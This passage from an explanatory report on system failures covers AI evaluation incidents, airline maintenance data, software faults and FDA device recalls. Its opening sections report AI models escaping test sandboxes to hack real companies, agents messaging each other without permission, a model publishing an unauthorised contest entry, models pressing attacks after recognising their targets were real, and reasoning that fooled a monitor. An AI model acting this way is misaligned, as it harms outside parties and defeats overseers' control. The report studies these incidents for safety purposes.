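After the replay, OpenAI restored limited internal access. Several weeks later it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no failure rates from before or after the pause. It also does not say how much people used the model, so an outsider cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate.

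### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, the day after that account appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the models' full ability, and relied on the test environment to contain them. It assumed the environment was highly isolated, but the models exploited unknown flaws in a supporting service that had internet access. OpenAI also had not foreseen how the models would respond to tasks they had no hope of solving. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents discussed tasks with one another without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed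 were among those 198. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real systems, in tests involving an outside company, Irregular, which acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally left internet access available. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. Anthropic has asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, state limits as instructions and monitor the tests as they run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google worked with its testing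 partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, while Meta said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

### Whether staged release worked

OpenAI presents the long-running model as a success for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Because only some staff had access and OpenAI was monitoring them, it could find the failures, pause the model and repair the gaps before more people used it. The GPT-4o case supports this view, since OpenAI gave that update to all its users within two days and recognised the problem only afterwards. The harm OpenAI describes from the long-running model was also small.

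But people found these failures only after the model had acted on real systems, and at least one action had effects that OpenAI could not reverse. The company quickly withdrew the unauthorised contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited its method, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating it. The leak helped the contest, but if the model had published a confidential document, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective.

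The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, not ordinary work, so critics cannot use it to show that OpenAI skipped testing. But it is also awkward for OpenAI, because it shows that restricting the number of users does not restrict which systems a model can reach. If the sandbox fails, a single employee's session can affect the public.

OpenAI could probably have foreseen part of the problem. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, so it had reason to expect that evaluations for shorter tasks would not be enough. It could have run longer tests in a better-sealed environment before giving staff access, though these may or may not have revealed the same failures. Someone might easily have thought to test the model's memory after two days, but a conflict between OpenAI's instructions and those of a public contest is harder to anticipate.

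The evidence therefore supports releasing a system in stages rather than to everyone at once. It does not show that OpenAI could have found these failures only through actual use, because the company did not try longer tests first.

In the Hugging Face case, the models misbehaved during training and testing, when limits on who may use a released model give no protection. OpenAI never intended to release the main model. It had already built new safeguards for the long-running model, but deliberately left them off in the hacking test.

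Noticing a failure also helps only if someone who can act on it finds out. According to OpenAI's timeline, one agent first sent another an unauthorised message on 12 May. In late May, one of the company's teams saw such messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

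OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

### What self-reported incidents leave out

A developer can report only the incidents it has found. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August, while collecting records for an outside reviewer, it found that the search had missed some runs with internet access. The missed runs included a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

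Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for review by Anthropic's model Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This result is much stronger than the one in July, although it still depends on an AI model recognising misbehaviour by related models. Anthropic found that one of its other monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident, because the misbehaving model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

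None of the four incidents was detected when it happened. Before the January incident was known, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking roughly three months to detect the earliest incident then known. The office pointed out that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Neither of the two hacked companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed.

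Early explanations can be wrong as well. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed their real targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation, and now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. In July Anthropic also saw some hope in the newest model, which stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats.

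Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has now built one, in which Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. OpenAI's account of its long-running model would be much more informative with figures like these. But Anthropic's figures come from a simulation, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

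Companies also decide which incidents to make public. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal reported it in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because the model had stopped itself each time, so in Google's view the safety checks had worked. Gemini's stopping counts in its favour, but it had already entered the systems by then, and other developers could have used the warning about the test environment.

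Meta confirmed its case after a press report, according to Fortune (2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the company's statement as very brief and vague.

The number of incidents is disputed. Irregular argued that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. Woodward's view makes more sense for counting the companies that models broke into, and Irregular's for counting the faults that engineers had to fix.

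Outside reviewers help, but a developer may limit what they examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. The independent study therefore excluded the warning signs from May and June, which OpenAI described in its own published account. Anthropic later gave METR wider access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information with it.

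A developer's admission that its tests missed something is fairly believable, because the admission is embarrassing and few outsiders could have discovered the failure. Its assurances that the failures were rare, mild or solved need more support, because it benefits from being believed. The number of incidents developers report is a poor way to compare their safety, since a developer that searches 481 million records will probably report more incidents than one that searches none, even if their models are equally safe.

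## Failure records: how software and physical parts fail differently

The incident reports above describe single failures. A record of many failures can also show when a type of system tends to fail, and so which checks are worth making. United Airlines compiled such records while lengthening the time between overhauls, to check that longer intervals did not make its aircraft less reliable.

### Six patterns of failure in airline parts

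Airlines used to assume that every part wears out, so they had mechanics overhaul parts at a fixed age. In 1961 a joint task force of US regulators and airlines concluded that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics", according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), which the US Department of Defense commissioned from United, presents the airline's evidence. For each type of item, United plotted the conditional probability of failure, the chance that an item that has reached a given age will fail in the next interval. For example, 69.2% of the engines of one jet engine model ran for 1,000 hours without failing, and 5.3% of the original group failed in the next 200 hours. The conditional probability of failure for those 200 hours was therefore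 0.053/0.692, or about 7.7%.

The curves fell into six patterns. The last three together made up 89%, according to Nowlan and Heap, and Reliabilityweb's *An Introduction to RCM* gives the separate figures.

| Pattern | Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and fairly steady, then rising sharply (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
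| C | Rising gradually, with no clear age at which wear-out begins | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then quickly reaching a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or changing very slowly | 68% |

Only the 6% of items in patterns A and B had a clear wear-out age, and these were mostly simple items such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades. Most complex items followed patterns C to F because they can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so their combined failures do not cluster around any one age.

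An overhaul at a fixed age does nothing for an item in pattern E, because its chance of surviving another 100 hours is the same whether it is new or ten years old. In pattern F the overhaul does harm, because it returns the item to the early period when failure is more likely. Suppose a radio has a 2% chance of failing in its first 100 hours and a 0.5% chance in every 100 hours after that. If it is left alone after the first 100 hours, its chance of failing over the next 1,000 hours is about 5%. If a workshop restores it to new condition every 1,000 hours, its chance of failing in each 1,000 hours is about 6.5%.

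Even when age matters, a fixed age limit can cost more than it saves. United's JT8D-7 engine, used on the Boeing 737, became somewhat more likely to fail as it aged. With no age limit, about 552 engines would fail per million hours of operation. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would cut the failures to about 416, but it would also mean overhauling 302 engines that were still working. Unless failures had other costs, such as cancelled flights, the limit would save money only if an overhaul cost less than about 45% as much as a repair.

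### Choosing a task for each failure mode

Nowlan and Heap replaced the general rule with reliability-centred maintenance (RCM), in which analysts choose tasks according to how each item can fail and what happens if it does. There are only four kinds of task, and each is suitable only under certain conditions:

- Inspect the item for signs that it is about to fail. This requires a detectable sign and a reasonably consistent interval between the sign and the failure.
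- Rework the item at a set age. This requires an age at which failures become much more likely, and most units must survive to that age. The rework must also restore the item's original resistance to failure.
- Discard the item at a set age. This suits parts such as turbine disks, which can break from metal fatigue with no reliable warning.
- Test a function whose loss the crew would not notice, such as a backup that operates only in an emergency.

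If a failure could endanger people and no task reduces the risk enough, the item needs a new design. For failures that only cost money, a task has to save more than it costs.

Inspection is the preferred task where it works, because sound units stay in service. In one of United's examples, sets of 24 bolts held air seals in a jet engine's turbine. Broken bolts stayed trapped inside, so a mechanic turned the fan slowly by hand and listened at the back of the engine for a rattle. The engine could keep flying with up to three broken bolts, but with four or more it needed an internal examination within 75 hours. A mechanic told only to "inspect the engine" would be unlikely to think of this check.

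RCM makes it harder to keep a task simply because the previous aircraft had it. The ultrasonic test on the Gotthard wheel, for instance, would probably have failed RCM's first condition for an inspection, because it gave only a limited indication of the stress where the cracks began. But RCM analysts still have to list the ways an item can fail, and a failure mode missing from the list gets no task.

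### Revising intervals with age exploration

Nobody has a failure curve for a part that has just entered service. Nowlan and Heap therefore start with cautious decisions and revise them as evidence arrives, a process they call age exploration. In its facilities maintenance guide, NASA (2008) defines it as finding the difference between the life people expect from equipment and the life its design can provide. The US submarine force used age exploration in the early 1970s to lengthen the time between overhauls.

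In a later example, the maintenance plan for torpedo tubes on Trident submarines required new hydraulic cylinders every 160 months. An engineer at SUBMEPP, the navy office that plans submarine maintenance, plotted failures against age for the cylinders that operate the slide valves and found that older cylinders did not fail more often. Most of the recorded defects were leaks that had not yet stopped a cylinder working, and existing pressure and timing tests could detect the decline early enough. The engineer cancelled the replacements, and SUBMEPP put the avoided cost at $2.3 million, according to Reliabilityweb.

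The calculation holds only if the cylinders remain as reliable at ages nobody has yet observed. This is a general limit of age exploration, because if mechanics always replace a part at 160 months, nobody can observe how it performs at 200. The usual answer is to extend the interval gradually and examine the oldest parts first.

That answer is less satisfactory for failures that kill people, because an airline can't wait for enough crashes to plot a curve. It can instead collect early signs of failure, such as small cracks. In the MD-11 case, Boeing had such a sign in the cracked lug, but it relied on a fatigue calculation when it asked for a longer inspection interval. Under age exploration, the cracked lug would have counted for more than the calculation.

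### How far one airline's figures apply

The 89% figure came from one airline's fleet, though it is widely quoted and sometimes applied to factories and power stations. A Swedish study in 1973 found 92%, and a US Navy study of surface ships in 1982 found 77%. Reliabilityweb reports that SUBMEPP's study of 52 types of submarine component found 71%. Random failure was therefore the main pattern in all four studies, but age mattered for about 29% of the submarine components, compared with 11% of United's items. One reason may be that seawater corrodes equipment.

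Some of the variation comes from how people keep records. High early failure rates appeared in 72% of United's items (patterns A and F) and in only 8% of SUBMEPP's. Navy crews run new vessels for a trial period before entries in the maintenance database begin, so many early failures probably never get recorded there.

The analyst's definitions also affect whether failures appear related to age. SUBMEPP counted a component as age-related only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. A component could go from a 10% to a 20% yearly failure rate over 33 years and still count as random. SUBMEPP usually reset a component's age only after a planned overhaul, not after unplanned repairs. With this method, a device containing a rubber bladder seemed to deteriorate gradually. When analysts also counted unplanned replacements,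 it had a clear wear-out age of 133 months.

The percentages also count types of item, without weighting them by how dangerous their failures are. The few items that wear out include the aircraft's structure. An airline that dropped all its age limits because 89% of items do not need them would take a serious risk with the rest.

### What software failure records contain

Software does not wear out, so its failures may not depend on age. They differ from physical failures in two other ways. Identical copies of a program share every fault, which is why Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance units at once. A tiny change in an input can also have a large effect. A beam that carries 1,000 kg will carry 900 kg and almost certainly 1,001 kg, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer the rest. The Ariane software could convert 32,767 but not 32,768, so success with one number did not show that the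 next would work.

Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified 520 faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. They used three main categories:

- Bohrbugs, named after the physicist Niels Bohr and his orderly model of the atom, cause the same failure whenever someone repeats the same steps. They made up about 61% of the faults.
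- Mandelbugs, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, seem to behave chaotically, because the failure depends on things like timing or what other programs are doing. About 32% were of this kind, not counting the next group.
- Ageing-related bugs are Mandelbugs that make failure more likely the longer the program runs, for example because it gradually fills its memory. They made up about 4%.

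There was too little information to classify the remaining 2%.

These categories of bug call for different remedies. Testers can find and remove a Bohrbug fairly easily. When a Mandelbug causes a failure, trying again may work, because the exact conditions are unlikely to recur. The Therac-25's typing fault looked like a Mandelbug to AECL's engineers, who could not reproduce it until they learned how fast the operator had typed. An operator can prevent a failure from an ageing-related bug by restarting the program in time.

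These shares don't necessarily apply to software faults in general, because spacecraft software is heavily tested, and testing removes Bohrbugs more readily than Mandelbugs. The study also counted distinct faults rather than how often each one caused a failure.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

If copies of a program share its faults, an obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write different programs for the same job and the programs vote on the result. Its appeal depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, and each of three programs fails once in 1,000 uses, two will fail together only about three times in a million uses.

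Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work together. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

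Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at the rates observed, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed.

A program from Virginia failed 323 times in the million tests, and a program from California failed on every one of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

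About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. These are mistakes in geometry and arithmetic, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for them. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

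Voting among three programs would still have helped. The published counts imply that a single program chosen at random failed on about 702 tests in a million, while at least two programs in a random group of three failed together on about 37. Voting would therefore have reduced failures about nineteenfold, but if the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. A designer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than thirty.

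All the programmers were students, and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson accept that their result may not extend to other applications, and say it does not mean that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development process would probably not do much to prevent shared failures. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need.

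The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because AI models can now write extra versions cheaply. Twenty-seven programs from one model may well share more mistakes than 27 from different students.

### The Patriot missile and the Boeing 787

A program can get worse the longer it runs if an error or a count builds up inside it. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery should have tried to intercept it but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock.

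The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer stored it in 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error had grown to:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

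A Scud travels at about 1,700 metres per second, so it covers more than 500 metres in that time. The radar searched the wrong place and did not detect the missile.

The designers had expected the Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles, which are slower than Scuds, and to run for only a few hours before moving. After eight hours the timing error is about 0.027 seconds, or some 47 metres for a Scud. The fault mattered in 1991 because the army was using the system against faster missiles and running it for longer. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had also added a more accurate time conversion, but not everywhere it was needed. The radar calculation depends on the difference between two times, and if both had carried the same error, it would largely have cancelled out.

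A restart would have set the clock back to zero. The army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, and had warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. The corrected software arrived there the day after the attack.

The Boeing 787 had a simpler fault, which Boeing found in the laboratory before it caused an accident. A counter in the control unit of each main generator overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then went into a fail-safe mode, and its generator stopped supplying electricity. In a 2015 airworthiness directive, the FAA warned that if the main units had all been switched on at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its AC power at once, even in flight.

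The directive did not explain the figure of 248 days, but it matches a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and is stored as a signed 32-bit number, which can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1:

2³¹ / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

Until Boeing had new software, the FAA required airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. If a crew missed one of these restarts, the aircraft would still have been powered continuously for no more than 240 days by the next.

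Restarting the units on a schedule was maintenance at a fixed age, a rule that had failed for most of United's parts but suited this fault. Failure became certain at an exact age, nearly every unit would survive to that age if left on, and a restart fully restored the unit. Restarting the units on different days would also have made the duplicates useful again, because their counters would no longer have overflowed at the same time.

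Such faults can also make a long safety record misleading. Suppose 1,000 control units each run for 100 days between restarts without a failure. Their combined record is 100,000 days, and the 3/t rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 per day. Yet every unit would fail if left on for 249 days. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, but this fault appears only in runs longer than any in the record.

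### Whether software itself can fail

Schäbe and Braband object to the term "software reliability". In their view software does not fail, and only a physical system running it can.

This is partly a matter of definition, but it means that a program has no failure rate of its own. Anyone quoting a failure rate must specify the machine, the inputs and the way people use the program. For example, the Patriot code that was tolerable against an aircraft after running for eight hours was useless against a Scud after 100 hours.

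Taken too literally, however, the claim could lead investigators to look for a broken component, as AECL's engineers did when they suspected a switch in the Therac-25. Most engineers say that software failed when its instructions produced the wrong result on a correctly working machine, and this usage is also reasonable. The disagreement has little practical effect as long as engineers record the conditions under which the wrong result occurred.

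A more important limit is that their mathematical model treats a restart as a repair even though the fault remains, because the fault is unlikely to be triggered again soon. That holds when the trigger is rare and random, but a restart would not have saved Ariane 5, because the same velocity would have stopped the unit again. A restart works very well for the Patriot and the 787, but their chance of failure rises with running time, and the model assumes that it stays steady.

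### Why a learned model can get worse

The weights of a trained AI model do not wear out either. Unless the developer changes them, the model will process the same input the same way next year, apart from any randomness built into how it chooses its answers. Its performance can still decline if the inputs or the correct answers change.

Suppose a model detects 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, about 67% of its alarms are correct (0.09 out of 0.135). If that share falls to 2%, only about 27% are correct (0.018 out of 0.067), even though the model and the disease are the same. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention to the alarms.

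Vela and colleagues measured this kind of decline in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on data from later periods. Performance got worse with time in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others did well for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly, so a good recent record did not rule out a sudden decline. These were fairly small prediction models, so the 91% figure may not apply to chatbots.

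Chatbots provide related evidence. OpenAI said it missed GPT-4o's flattery partly because its review had not kept up with a change in what people were asking for. Its long-running model also retained instructions less well late in a run. This problem is more like the Patriot's than like changing data, because it depends on how long a session has lasted, and starting a new one might help.

Retraining a model on recent data can restore its performance, but the new version may have new faults, as the GPT-4o update did. Overhauling a part that was working well can likewise cause early failures. A developer who retrains every month therefore still has to test each new version.

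Models used to check one another can make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce agreement about a third of the time. A second model from another company can still catch some errors, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

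The table compares typical cases, but many systems combine all three, such as a car with worn brakes, a conventional braking program and a learned model that recognises pedestrians.

| | Physical parts | Conventional software | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Wear, fatigue, corrosion, sudden overload or a design fault | A fault in the specification or code that certain inputs, timing or running times trigger | Gaps or errors in training, or inputs that differ from the training data |
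| Warning signs | Often cracks, leaks, noise or vibration, though some parts give none | Often none; sometimes growing memory use, clock error or unexplained stops | Falling accuracy, changing inputs or more complaints; sometimes none |
| Effect of duplication | Large benefit if the parts fail independently | Almost none against shared faults if the copies are identical; some benefit from different programs | Little from identical copies; some from different models, which still share many errors |
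| Effect of age | Clear wear-out in a minority of items, and often more failures when new | None on the code, but failures can become more likely as a program runs | None on the weights, but performance can fall as the world changes or a session grows longer |
| Useful checks | Inspection for early signs; age limits where records support them | Tests at the limits of each input; long test runs; planned restarts | Regular tests on recent data; long test sessions; full tests after retraining |

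## Recall records of medical devices approved by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most new medical devices onto the market after comparing them with older ones. It also publishes recalls, so researchers can check how tens of thousands of devices approved this way performed afterwards.

### How the 510(k) route works

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market with a similar intended use. The predicate may itself have reached the market by this route. The company does not have to run a trial on patients first. Over 95% of new devices take this route, according to Yale Daily News (2023).

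The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials.

A 510(k) predicate has to meet weaker conditions than a railway "reference system", which must still qualify for approval today. US law lets a company cite a predicate that its maker has recalled for safety reasons. Only Congress can change this, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*.

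### How small differences add up

Each device in a chain of predicates may resemble the one before it, while the last has little in common with the first. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint, traced the predicates of 98 AI programs that help doctors read medical images. One chain runs as follows:

1. OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018, looks for bone fractures.
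2. Transpara cited OsteoDetect as its predicate, but looks for signs of breast cancer.
3. A later program that descends from Transpara looks for prostate cancer.

In another branch, a program that detects a collapsed lung cited a fracture detector. Youssef and colleagues accept that such pairs may meet the FDA's definition of equivalence, but consider them far from equivalent in diagnostic function. They found these mismatches only among the 25 programs in the two groups that help with diagnosis. The other 73 programs, which mostly alert doctors to urgent scans, matched their original predicates.

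Performance can also drift when the purpose stays the same. Suppose reviewers accept a new device if its failure rate is at most 5% higher than its predicate's, a difference that few tests could detect. If the rate rises by 5% in every generation, after ten generations it is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original. Reviewers might reject the tenth device if they compared it with the original, but they compare it with the ninth. In practice some generations will improve on their predicates, so a long chain need not end in a worse device.

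The first device in a chain may have little public evidence behind it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, when the US began reviewing devices in this way, and the FDA's website has no safety information on them. The FDA's database lacked the summaries for another six, and the summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but a surgeon could not check it.

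### Devices with recalled predicates

In a recall, a company removes a product from the market or corrects it, usually voluntarily. Class I recalls, the most serious, involve a high probability of harm or death. Class II recalls involve temporary or reversible harm, and Class III recalls involve little or no risk, as Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* explains.

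*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 devices with identified predicates, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The study also covered 265 later devices that had cited the recalled ones as predicates. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices whose predicates were matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

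The absolute risk may still be small. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. If that were the normal risk, multiplying it by 6.4 would give about 2%.

Most of the companies could not have known that the predicate device would be recalled when they cited it. Only about one in four of the earlier devices had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next generation, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Unsafe Medical Devices Gain FDA Approval Through Legal Loophole*. A ban on citing recalled devices would therefore have blocked only a minority of these pairs. In the others, the two devices may have shared a fault that nobody had yet discovered, which a ban can't prevent.

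*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker link in a larger sample. Of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. The probability of recall was about 9 percentage points higher for the fewer than 1% of devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. This fits the idea that a longer record is better evidence, but older predicates may also be more common among simple products.

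### Why the link does not prove a cause

Devices with recalled predicates can be recalled more often than other devices even if the choice of predicate has no effect on safety. Suppose 10% of devices are infusion pumps, each with a 10% chance of a serious recall, and the rest are thermometers with a 0.1% chance. Each device has a predicate of the same type, and a predicate's recall does not affect the next device. Most devices with recalled predicates will still be pumps, so about 9.2% of the devices with recalled predicates will have a serious recall, compared with 1.0% of the others. This roughly ninefold gap comes entirely from the difference in risk between pumps and thermometers.

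Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this distortion, but matching removes only the differences researchers match on. A device and its predicate may also come from the same factory, contain the same complex parts, or belong to a company that recalls products readily.

Eric Henry, a compliance adviser at a law firm, raised two other objections in an interview in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023). A company may have fixed the predicate before anyone cited it, and a later design change may have caused the new device's recall. Henry's firm advises manufacturers, but both points are reasonable. He still thought companies should monitor their predicates for problems, which would be useful whether or not the link is causal.

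Existing studies do not show whether review by comparison caused the recalls, because they do not compare the recalled devices with similar ones that had gone through a stricter review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but nearly all devices do. Compared with 510(k) devices, those with premarket approval had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Clinical trials probably did not make them more dangerous, since the FDA reserves premarket approval for devices that can do the most harm, such as those that keep a patient alive.

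Another count gives the opposite result. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites figures for 20 large companies in which orthopaedic devices cleared through 510(k) had 11.5 times as many recalls per device as those with premarket approval. The two counts cover different products and may also define "device" differently, since the second includes far more premarket approvals.

Stricter review may also be a poor predictor of recalls. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most features of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. With so few devices, the study could have missed moderate effects.

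### The case for the route

The 510(k) route lets companies sell modest improvements without repeating a full trial. If every improved alarm on an infusion pump needed a full trial, some companies would keep selling the old alarm. The route is also faster. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024, compared with 372 days for the De Novo route. New kinds of device are harder to judge, which probably explains some of the difference.

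Serious recalls are also rare, as the plastic surgery figures show. For a product that closely resembles a well-understood predicate, a new trial might be expensive and reveal little. The case for skipping a trial is much weaker for a device with a new purpose or technology.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Many AI devices have predicates without any AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and traced more than a third of them to non-AI devices in the first generation of predicates. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next in a chain, especially in radiology. Little had changed by 2024, when 50 of the 141 different predicates that Almarie and colleagues identified had no AI. Even if a scanner's good safety record shows that its electronics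 are sound, regulators cannot use it to tell how often a learned model will miss a tumour.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. One device could have many events, so a few devices may strongly affect these figures.

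The share of devices still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The yearly risk of a first recall fell from about 3.4% in the first year to 1.6% in years two and three and 0.9% in years four and five. Many airline parts show a similar pattern of early failure. For software, a likely explanation is that the faults were present at launch and users found them within months.

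Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. They did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, a factor that mattered in a later study.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024, at a median of 15 months after authorisation. The simple recall rates were:

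| Group | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The threefold difference between devices with and without a clinical study became much smaller once a statistical model adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no earlier warnings, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The 95% intervals were roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, so a clinical study may make little difference or a large one. The model is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero, to reduce the risk of noise appearing as a pattern.

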